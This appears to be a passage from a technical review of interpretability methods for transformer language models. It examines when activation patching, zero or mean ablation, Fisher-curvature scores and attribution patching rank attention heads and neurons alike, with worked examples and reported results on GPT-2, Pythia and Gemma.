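A single neuron's activation is one number, so every possible replacement lies on one line. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each replacement as a dose along that line. A dose of 1 is the clean value, −1 is the value on the partner prompt and 0 is the midpoint, while the dose for zero ablation depends on the data. A head's activation is a vector, so zero and the mean usually lie off the line through the two prompts' activations. The choice of replacement therefore changes the direction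 of $\delta$ as well as its length.

A swap can also move an activation further than a deletion does. Suppose a network decides by the sign of a sum to which two components each contribute −0.5. Deleting either one leaves a sum of −0.5, so the decision stays the same. If each would contribute +1 on another prompt, patching either one from that prompt gives a sum of +0.5 and reverses the decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of components from two upward, there are cases where patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one leaves it unchanged.

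### When the code removes the wrong thing

"Zero out head 3" can describe two different operations. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64 numbers, and the model multiplies the combined 768 by the output matrix to get another 768. Zeroing head 3's 64 numbers before the multiplication removes that head. Each number after the multiplication combines all 12 heads, so zeroing the same 64 positions there removes part of their combined output instead. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second operation in an existing implementation and compared the two.

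In the copying task used for the test, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. One should therefore check that the code intervenes on the intended component before trying to explain why patching and curvature disagree.

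The correct version gave a very stable ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the data. In the half that Huang had not used to select the top five heads, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But there was little evidence that these heads were specific to copying. Huang compared their effects on copying and on arithmetic, and the difference was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads ($p=0.078$), and even less so in a larger rerun ($p=0.274$). The ranking may therefore reflect general disruption, even though it is reproducible.

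### What the readout can register

Zhang and Nanda held the patching procedure fixed and changed the readout. With KL divergence, the patching effect is the reduction in distance from the clean prediction,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\|p_{\text{corrupted}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\|p_{\text{patched}}).$$

When the metric is probability, the patching effect is the rise in the probability of the clean answer. Probability cannot fall below zero, and after the swap the original correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Two heads in GPT-2 small reduce the logit of the correct name. One of them, head 10 in layer 11 (counting from zero), had an effect of −0.022, which was less than the two standard deviations from the average that Zhang and Nanda required for detection. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected the head. With three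 unrelated names, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads, while logit difference still detected them.

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference partly because it cancels out components that raise the logits of all names equally. This metric is useful for studying which name the model predicts, but it misses components that help the model predict a name at all, which KL divergence would count.

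Accuracy is coarser than any of these. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could reduce its score. It got 99.5% of the copying problems right, but an ablation could make the model considerably less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer changed in both cases.

### Why a zero effect does not mean an unused component

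If a component outputs the same activation on both prompts, then $\delta=0$ and its patching effect is zero, however much the network relies on it. For example, a head that signals "the next word is a name" would have no effect on the prompts about Mary and John, because a name comes next in both. The same head could have a large effect on another pair of prompts.

A component can also have no measurable effect because others make up for its loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified eight "backup name movers", the heads with the largest direct influence on the answer after the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its own version of the experiment, the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as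 much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a toy model in which the masking is complete. One component passes on its input $u$. A second component adds nothing while the first one works but supplies $u$ if the first one's output changes, so the final output is $u$ either way. Setting the first component to zero therefore has no effect, even though it normally supplies the whole answer.

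The backup is just as hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart. They instead measured each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method works only if the analyst already knows which heads to remove first.

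Ahmad and colleagues dispute that a backup switches on when a component is deleted. They note that a single deletion cannot distinguish a switch from a response that changes steadily with the size of the disturbance. In each of four language models, they disturbed one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict, using graded amounts, and measured the contributions of later parts of the network. Of 81 such parts, 68 responded reliably along a straight line, and 52 of these were "counterweights", whose contribution to the verdict rose as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three amounts predicted the response at intermediate amounts with a median error of 9% of its range. On this account, the counterweights already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and deletion reduces their opposition. The intermediate measurements do not rule out other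 smooth curves. The proportion of counterweights may also not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose parts whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

### The natural indirect effect and hidden interactions

In causal mediation analysis, the quantity behind a patching score is the natural indirect effect: the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through one component, the mediator. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the clean and corrupted prompts, and $a$ and $a'$ the component's activations on them. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define

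$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb E\bigl[M_x(a)-M_x(a')\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{PIE}=\mathbb E\bigl[M_{x'}(a)-M_{x'}(a')\bigr].$$

The NIE is the loss from damaging the clean run. The PIE, or pure indirect effect, is the gain from restoring the corrupted run. (Judea Pearl's original definition gave the name "natural indirect effect" to what is here the PIE, so a paper that uses the term may mean either direction.) The difference between them is an interaction,

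$$\mathrm{INT}=\mathrm{NIE}-\mathrm{PIE},$$

which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing. In the illustrative pair above, the NIE is 0.7, the PIE is 1.75 and the interaction is −1.05. The head adds less when the other components also have the clean prompt, as one would expect if some of them do the same job.

The interaction comes from the residual stream, which carries information past every component. Let $\delta_M=a-a'$ be the change in the component and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that, for one pair of prompts and a smooth readout,

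$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^\top\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the readout with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the clean, corrupted and two patched runs. The interaction disappears if the readout is linear there, and it tends to be small when the prompts are nearly alike. A Fisher score does not contain this curvature, because it differentiates the KL divergence with respect to weights.

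Zhang and Nanda patched only in the restoring direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in both the restoring and damaging directions, and found that agreement between the two rankings depended heavily on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a task where only a singular or plural word changed. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the names swapped places and 0.509 when three unrelated names replaced them. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. Two patching studies with the same model, components and prompts can therefore report very different rankings if one restores and the other damages.

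Each direction misses a different group of heads. The name mover with the largest PIE, 2.575, has an interaction of −2.281, so its NIE is only 0.294 and it ranks twelfth by NIE. Four backup heads that rank between 4th and 12th by PIE fall to between 15th and 128th by NIE. Ranking by PIE, however, misses most of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. The corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, so when one of these heads is restored, the others still have no repetition to detect.

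Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured the heads' effects after removing the name movers, and found that the backups are not all alike. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect with or without the name movers, so they work alongside them rather than replacing them. Another head changed from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24), which fits a head that counteracts the name movers better than one that is inactive until they are removed.

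Interactions between groups of heads can make a larger ablation less harmful. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas replacing all 144 heads' activations lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit has been replaced, so adding up scores measured one head at a time would not have predicted this result.

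## Under what conditions should the two rankings agree?

A change to a component's weights can affect the prediction only through the component's activations. We can therefore describe both methods in terms of shifts in activations, and compare those shifts to derive when the two rankings should agree.

### A weight change is a patch

Let a component's parameters move by $u$, and let $\Delta a(x;u)$ be the resulting change in its activation on input $x$. Ji and colleagues show that adding $\Delta a$ to the activation in the original network gives exactly the same prediction as changing the weights. Every later component has the same weights and receives the same residual stream in both runs, so its output is the same. The patch has to cover every position, because the weights act at every position. They checked this with random weight changes to one MLP layer and one head of Pythia-1B. The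 log-probabilities of the patched and reweighted models were identical for the MLP layer and differed by at most 0.00002, a rounding error, for the head.

The converse holds for a single input. If a linear layer receives the vector $h$ and we want its output to shift by $\delta$, the weight change

$$\Delta W=\frac{\delta h^\top}{\|h\|^2}$$

has the right effect, since $\Delta W h=\delta$. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses this construction to turn a disturbance of the input into an equivalent disturbance of the weights. But the same $\Delta W$ shifts the output on any other input $h'$ by $\delta\,(h\cdot h')/\|h\|^2$, whereas a patch on one prompt leaves the other prompts alone.

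Over a whole data set, a single weight change would have to produce all the activation shifts that patching causes. Zero ablation meets this condition, because setting the component's output weights and bias to zero has the same effect. Mean ablation of an MLP layer also meets it if it uses one mean for all positions, because the output weights can be set to zero and the output bias to the mean. A swap between matched prompts usually doesn't meet it, because the shift on each prompt depends on the prompt it is paired with.

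### The shared quadratic form

For a small shift $\delta$ on input $x$, the KL divergence between the original and patched predictions is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_a(x)\,\delta,\qquad F_a=J_a^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J_a,$$

where $J_a$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derived this formula for steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. $F_a$ is the Fisher matrix with respect to the activation, and it has the same form as the Gauss–Newton matrix for the weights. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that such a matrix is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence at zero shift, just as the Fisher matrix for the weights is.

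In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) compared this prediction with the measured divergence in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They moved the residual stream along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted and measured values agreed closely.

The Fisher matrix for the weights comes from the same $F_a$. To first order, a parameter change $u$ shifts the activation by $B(x)u$, where column $b_i$ of $B$ is the shift per unit of parameter $i$. (*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) calls this the pushforward of the weight change and uses it to turn weight changes into steering vectors.) Substituting $B(x)u$ for $\delta$ gives

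$$F_c=\mathbb E_x\bigl[B^\top F_aB\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{tr}\,F_c=\mathbb E_x\sum_i b_i^\top F_a\,b_i.$$

A small patch measures $F_a$ along one shift per input, while the Fisher trace sums the values of $F_a$ along the shifts that all the parameters can produce.

We can work out this sum for a component's output matrix $W$ at one position, where $a=Wh$. Raising $W_{ij}$ by a small amount moves $a_i$ by that amount times $h_j$, so the matrix contributes $\mathbb E[\|h\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_a]$ to the trace. If we measure weights in units of their root-mean-square $\omega$, the contribution is $\omega^2$ times as large. For a matrix whose entries have no special relation to $h$, the activation has squared length $\|a\|^2\approx d\,\omega^2\|h\|^2$, where $d$ is its number of entries. The contribution is then about

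$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\|a\|^2\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,F_a}{d}\Bigr].$$

This quantity is the curvature for a shift as long as the activation, averaged over all directions. The gain Fisher, $\mathbb E[a^\top F_a a]$, is the curvature for a shift of the same length in the activation's own direction. The two match if the component writes to the residual stream in directions to which the model's output has average sensitivity.

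However, sensitivity in any one direction can differ greatly from the average. Shafran and Geva found that the effective number of directions to which the output responds had a median between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's width. If all the sensitivity of a 4,000-dimensional stream were spread evenly over 25 dimensions, a unit shift within those 25 would cause 160 times the divergence of a random unit shift. Patches are unlikely to shift activations in random directions. Shafran and Geva took the difference between average activations on texts that did and did not express a concept, and found that the output was 90% more sensitive along it than along random directions. Since their measure is the square root of the curvature, this would mean roughly 3.6 times the divergence for a step of the same length. Prompt-pair shifts are also differences between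 activations, so a trace that averages over all directions may underestimate their effect, and by an amount that varies between components.

In the limit of small shifts, activation patching ranks components the same way as the Fisher trace if the replacement activations come from adding Gaussian noise to each component's weights instead of from other prompts. This noise causes an average divergence proportional to the trace, and patching the resulting activations into the original network causes the same divergence.

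### Signed readouts

When the readout $M$ is a logit difference, the expansion starts one order earlier. As Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it,

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the readout with respect to the activation. For a small shift the first term dominates. Halving $\delta$ halves the effect, and reversing $\delta$ reverses its sign. Halving the same shift cuts the KL divergence to a quarter, and reversing it changes nothing.

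With a single input and only two possible tokens, these differences do not affect the ranking. The Fisher matrix is then $p(1-p)\,\nabla M\,\nabla M^\top$, and the divergence is $\tfrac12p(1-p)(\nabla M\cdot\delta)^2$, so KL and the absolute change in the logit difference rank patches in the same order. The rankings can differ when we average over inputs. A component whose patch raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero but a positive average divergence.

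A larger vocabulary causes a second kind of disagreement. Suppose the readout is the total probability of a chosen set of tokens, and let $r$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. Shafran and Geva show that a small shift changes this probability by

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,J_a\delta)=\sigma_p(J_a\delta)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,J_a\delta),$$

with all three statistics taken over the vocabulary and weighted by the current probabilities. The first factor equals $\sqrt{\delta^\top F_a\delta}$, so it carries the same information as the small-shift KL divergence. The second is small when the chosen tokens are very unlikely or already nearly certain. The third depends on whether the shift favours those tokens or others, and it can be negative. In tests on 50 concepts, a low first factor reduced the effect of an intervention by 84% and a low second factor by 95%, while poor alignment could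 make an intervention suppress the concept it was meant to promote. A curvature score includes only the first of the three factors.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues show in experiments on GPT-2 small that interventions with equal effects on one readout can have unequal effects on the other. They used several steering methods to change the inflection of a predicted verb (for example, from "run" to "runs"), adjusting each method to cause the same change in the probability of the target form. Five standard methods disturbed the remaining tokens more than a method based on $F_a$ did, with KL divergences larger by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5.

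A researcher can keep the logit difference and change the curvature score instead. Replacing $F_a$ with $\nabla M\,\nabla M^\top$ gives the average squared gradient of the logit difference with respect to the weights. This score uses the same readout as the patch, but it still has no sign.

### Zero, mean and swap

With a KL readout, the size of the patching effect depends on how the replacement activation is distributed. Suppose that $F_a$ is roughly the same matrix $F$ on every input, and let the component's activation have mean $m$ and covariance $C$. Averaging $\delta^\top F\delta$ over inputs gives:

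| Replacement | Shift | Average of $\delta^\top F\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-a$ | $\mathrm{tr}(FC)+m^\top Fm$ |
| Mean | $m-a$ | $\mathrm{tr}(FC)$ |
| Activation from an independent input | $a'-a$ | $2\,\mathrm{tr}(FC)$ |

Zero ablation measures the second moment of the activation, mean ablation measures its variance, and an independent swap measures twice its variance, each weighted by sensitivity. The factor of two arises because the original and replacement activations are independent, so their variances add. The gain Fisher equals the zero-ablation value, even when $F_a$ varies between inputs.

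Statisticians know the factor of two from linear regression. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling one input variable among the data points changes the predictions by twice its squared coefficient times its squared deviations from the mean. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), shuffling a variable with coefficient $\beta$ raises the loss by $2\beta^2$, while the variance of the variable's contribution is $\beta^2$. The factor is the same for every variable, so it does not change the ranking.

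Li and Janson's results on the Mary-and-John task fit this part of the comparison. They report that, for the median component, their optimal constant had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that resampling had about 1.9 times the effect of mean ablation, though a ratio of medians is only a rough guide.

Another of their results contradicts the assumption. If $F_a$ were constant and the shifts small, the best constant replacement would be the mean, which minimises the average squared deviation under any fixed $F$. The optimal constant would then have done as much damage as the mean, but it did only a third as much. Either the network's sensitivity varies with the activation, or the shifts are too large for a quadratic estimate, or both. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions changed with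 the context, which supports the first explanation. When sensitivity varies, an independent swap still does at least as much damage as mean ablation in the quadratic estimate, but not necessarily twice as much.

Matched prompts are not independent, so a swap between them need not give twice the variance. Any part of the activation that both prompts share cancels in $a'-a$, even if it varies widely from pair to pair. Researchers often want this cancellation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the ability to isolate one language task and ignore general grammar as an advantage of mean and resample ablation.

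### A large constant output

The term $m^\top Fm$ can reverse a ranking even in a network with no nonlinearity before the softmax. Let the log-odds of token A against token B be $a_1+a_2$. Component 1 outputs 2 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. Component 2 outputs 0.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, so the log-odds are 2.5 and 1.5 respectively.

Scaling a component's output changes the log-odds in proportion to that output, so the gain Fisher is the average of $p(1-p)\,a_i^2$. The squares are 4 and 0.25 on both prompts, which gives component 1 a score sixteen times that of component 2. The interventions on the clean prompt give:

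| Measure | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain Fisher, averaged over both prompts | 0.44 | 0.027 |
| Change in log-odds, zero ablation | −2 | −0.5 |
| Change in log-odds, mean ablation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Change in log-odds, swap | 0 | −1 |

Zero ablation ranks the components in the same order as the gain Fisher, and its ratio of 4 becomes 16 when squared. The swap reverses the order. The size of the shift does not cause this reversal, since the log-odds are exactly linear in both activations. The order reverses because component 1 supplies most of the preference for A, while component 2 supplies the whole difference between the prompts.

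This example also shows why it matters how the prompts are paired and whether the effects keep their signs. Component 2 has a variance of 0.25, but its squared shift in the swap is 1, four times the variance, because each prompt's partner always has the opposite value. If the replacement came from either prompt at random, half the swaps would change nothing and the average squared shift would be 0.5, twice the variance. Zeroing component 2 changes the log-odds by −0.5 on the clean prompt and +0.5 on the corrupted one, so the signed effects average to zero.

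The distance between zero ablation and a swap depends on the size of this constant part. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where the clean value is 1 and the partner's value is −1, a neuron that outputs 5.5 on the clean prompt and 4.5 on the partner reaches zero at a dose of −10. The closer the two outputs are, the more extreme the dose needed to reach zero.

Real components do have large constant outputs. Ji and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on closing nested brackets in artificial strings and measured the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect closing bracket. Setting all eight heads of the first layer to zero lowered the logit difference by 1.78, from 3.56. Replacing their outputs with the average at each position lowered it by only 0.14, so most of the heads' contribution was the same from one string to the next. On brackets in natural text, zeroing lowered the logit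 difference by 2.28 and averaging lowered it by 1.69, so the heads' output depended much more on the particular input.

### Redundant components

In the constant-output example the curvature score is large and the swap score is zero. When two components can each do the same job, both scores can be zero. Let the log-odds be

$$4\bigl(1-(1-u_1)(1-u_2)\bigr),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the outputs of two components, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. (This is a scaled version of an example by Ji and colleagues.) The clean log-odds are 4. The derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $4(1-u_2)$, which is zero at $u_2=1$, and the same holds with the components exchanged. Replacing either output with 0 also leaves the log-odds at 4, but replacing both reduces them to 0, a change of −4. The KL divergence for the joint swap is 0.60.

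On the clean prompt, the gain Fisher and the single swap agree perfectly here, but neither identifies the components that produce the answer. The full two-by-two Fisher matrix doesn't help, because all its entries are zero. The only nonzero second derivative of the log-odds is the mixed one, −4, which affects the KL divergence only at fourth order, through a term proportional to $(1-u_1)^2(1-u_2)^2$.

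Patching in the restoring direction does find the components. On the corrupted prompt, setting either output to 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 4. The interaction is the damaging effect minus the restoring effect, 0 − 4 = −4, which equals the mixed derivative times the two unit shifts, as in the formula of Vaidvanathan and colleagues. The curvature with respect to one component's activation is likewise 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, where that component alone could change the answer.

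The first-layer heads of Pythia-1B came close to this extreme during training. After 32,000 steps, zeroing all eight together lowered the logit difference by 2.80, while the drops from zeroing each one separately added up to 0.078. Computing curvature for the whole group might not reveal this redundancy. Ji and colleagues prove that, for a quadratic loss, a group's smooth count of constrained directions never exceeds the sum of its members' counts, whereas the effect of a joint ablation can far exceed the sum of the individual effects.

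### Conditions for agreement

For each component with a nonzero trace, define $k_c$ by

$$\mathbb E_x[\delta^\top F_a\delta]=k_c\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c.$$

Five conditions are together sufficient for the two rankings to agree when each patch changes one component at a time in the run where we measure curvature. The first three are that we measure patching effects and curvature on the same inputs, the readout is KL divergence, and the shifts caused by patching are small. The patching effect is then $\tfrac12k_c\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c$, and the rankings are identical when $k_c$ is the same for all components. This requires the other two conditions, which are that each component's shifts are typical of those its parameters can produce and that the parameters of different components are in comparable units.

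The values of $k_c$ are unlikely to be exactly equal across components, but a bound on their ratio still limits how much the rankings can disagree. If the largest $k_c$ is ten times the smallest, any two components whose traces differ by more than a factor of ten must appear in the same order in both rankings. Components with closer traces may be ordered differently.

The gain Fisher needs fewer conditions to agree with patching. If the patch scales the component's output down only slightly, it is enough that both methods use the same inputs and that the patch's effect is measured by KL divergence, because the directions match by construction and the units of the weights cancel. For full zero ablation, the quadratic estimate must also keep the components in the same order all the way to zero.

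Little interaction is not necessary for any of these results. It becomes necessary when a study patches in the restoring direction, so that the rest of the network is processing the other prompt, or when it uses single scores to choose a group. Each of the six conditions prevents a particular failure:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Same inputs | A head that matters only on the patching prompts gets a low average curvature |
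| Same readout | Effects of opposite sign cancel in one score, or changes to other tokens count in only one |
| Small shift | The effect levels off or grows faster than the quadratic estimate |
| Typical shifts | A component with a large constant output scores high on curvature and zero on a swap |
| Comparable coordinates | Rescaling a head's value and output matrices moves it up or down the curvature ranking |
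| Little interaction | The damaging and restoring rankings differ, or redundant components all score zero |

The first condition can be relaxed if the two sets of inputs overlap enough. Ji and colleagues show that if every input is between $b$ and $B$ times as common in one set as in the other, the average KL divergence for a given weight change also differs between the sets by a factor between $b$ and $B$. With $b=\tfrac12$ and $B=2$, components whose curvature scores differ by more than a factor of four must rank in the same order on both sets. This guarantee does not hold if the patching prompts never occur in the text used for curvature.

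Some test networks satisfy the last condition far more easily than trained ones do. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that translates programs into network weights. These networks store each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and in 99 of the 129 the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair. Good agreement between the rankings in a compiled network would therefore be weak evidence that they agree in a trained language model.

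These conditions are sufficient, but the rankings can agree to some degree even when several of them fail. Every score here except the purely signed ones contains $F_a$, and a component whose output later layers do not use has $F_a=0$, so it scores zero on all of those scores. If components differ much more in how much later layers use them than in their shifts, both rankings will mainly follow use. The Fisher trace and a patching score can therefore correlate moderately even if $k_c$ varies a good deal, so a moderate correlation does not show that the two methods measure the same thing.

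## How much of the disagreement comes from the size of the change?

We can isolate the effect of size by comparing a tiny change with a full patch while keeping the component, the prompts, the direction of the shift and the readout the same. Any remaining disagreement comes from how far the activation moves.

### A saturated gate

Let a component output a single number $h$, which is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A later layer turns it into a contribution to the logit difference of

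$$f(h)=4\,\sigma(10h),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so the later layer acts as a gate that is open on the clean prompt and shut on the corrupted one. At $h=1$ the slope of $f$ is only 0.0018. The swap changes $h$ by −2, so the change in $f$ estimated from the slope is about −0.004, but the actual change is about −4.

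| Share of the swap | $h$ | Change predicted by the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.0004 | −0.001 |
| 25% | 0.5 | −0.0009 | −0.027 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.0018 | −2.00 |
| 75% | −0.5 | −0.0027 | −3.97 |
| 100% | −1 | −0.0036 | −4.00 |

Almost 99% of the change happens between a quarter and three quarters of the way. Measuring the slope on the corrupted prompt would not help, because $f$ is just as flat at $h=-1$.

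Suppose a second component adds $0.1h'$ to the logit difference, where $h'$ also goes from 1 to −1. Its slope exactly predicts the change of −0.2. The slopes rank this component far above the gate, but full swaps show the gate's effect to be 20 times as large, so the size of the change alone can reverse a ranking.

The Fisher matrix fails here too. If there are only two tokens and their logit difference is $f(h)-2$, the swap changes the difference from 2 to −2. The KL divergence is 1.52, but the quadratic estimate is 0.0000007. This estimate is too low, while the parabola in the first two-token example was too high at large distances, so a quadratic estimate can err in either direction.

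### Attribution patching

The slope calculation for the gate is an example of attribution patching, which estimates a patching effect as $\nabla M\cdot\delta$. If we move the activation only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from $a$ to $a+\delta$, measure the change in the readout and divide by $\epsilon$, the result approaches $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Attribution patching is therefore the small-change limit of a full patch, and comparing the two isolates the effect of the size of the change. A Fisher score usually differs from a full patch in the direction, the data or the readout as well.

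The speed of attribution patching matters most when there are many small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers usually then run exact activation patching on the components with the largest estimates. This catches overestimates, but a component whose effect is badly underestimated may never be tested exactly.

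Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses, the first of which is saturated attention. An attention head scores each position by multiplying a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score, as in the gate above, so a weight near 0 or 1 changes very little when the score changes slightly. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after the swap and using gradients only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, this accounted for most of the improvement on the pair of prompts they examined.

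The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 20 times too small even though the indirect estimate was off by less than a quarter. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Two of the most serious misses that this corrected were components with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of strong cancellation. A third was a component with no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation cannot explain it. The method with both corrections is called AtP\*.

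### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the expansion of the patching effect given earlier, this error consists of the second-order term $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the readout's Hessian with respect to the activation, and a remainder $\Phi(\delta)$. If $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the path, then $|\Phi|\le L\|\delta\|^3/6$. Halving the shift $\delta$ divides the second-order term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

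Computing the first part does not require the whole matrix. Differentiating the number $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more gives the vector $H\delta$, and multiplying that by $\delta$ gives $\delta^\top H\delta$. This takes nearly three times as long as attribution patching alone. Zhang and Wang use the result both to correct the estimate and to judge it, through a reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

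A score near 0 supports the linear estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The saturated gate's score of 10 is a clear warning, but the correction only moves the estimate from −0.004 to −0.04, still a hundredth of the actual change, because the second derivative at $h=1$ is tiny too. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

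The curvature comes mainly from later layers. Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of the readout with that of the neuron's own activation function. Across three models, the readout's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

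They tested their method on the five components with the largest patching effects, dividing the average error of its estimates by the range of the true effects. The table gives these errors as percentages for attention heads. The corruption in the "names" task swaps the two names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the "years" task, the model has to give a later year after text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and in the "facts" task it has to complete a factual statement. Both use a random token as the corruption.

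| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 small | Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Attribution patching is much more accurate for the typical head, with a median relative error over all heads of between 4% and 7% in four of the smaller models. The large errors are therefore concentrated in the heads that matter most. The error also depends on the component. For MLP neurons, the median error was about 33% to 35% when they were measured before their activation function, but only 4% to 6% when they were measured after it, where the patch skips one nonlinear step.

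These errors change the rankings. Zhang and Wang compared the orderings of all heads by attribution patching and by full patching, using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on how many pairs appear in the same order in both. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the two methods ordered between a seventh and a third of all pairs of heads differently. This is the most direct estimate available of how the size of the change affects a ranking. The two methods shared 78% to 88% of their top five heads on the names task, but only 31% to 47% on the facts task.

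Attribution patching can miss a large effect. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the names task, has a patching effect of 0.765, which ranks 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would drop it. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it. Across all heads, though, the second-order term changed Kendall's $\tau$ by at most 0.015, so it is mainly useful for deciding whether to keep heads near a cutoff.

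### When one correction is not enough

On the names task in Pythia-410M, adding the second-order term raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to shifts so large that the terms beyond second order dominate. They divide the path into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the error in proportion to $1/K^2$. With five steps, the error dropped to 18.0%.

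The gate behaves similarly. One step gives an estimate of −0.04, two steps give −10, five give −3.44 and ten give −4.01. The two-step estimate overshoots because its second step starts at $h=0$, where the slope is 10, and applies that slope to the whole remaining distance.

Integrated gradients drops the second derivative and averages the slope along the whole path:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\delta\cdot\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt.$$

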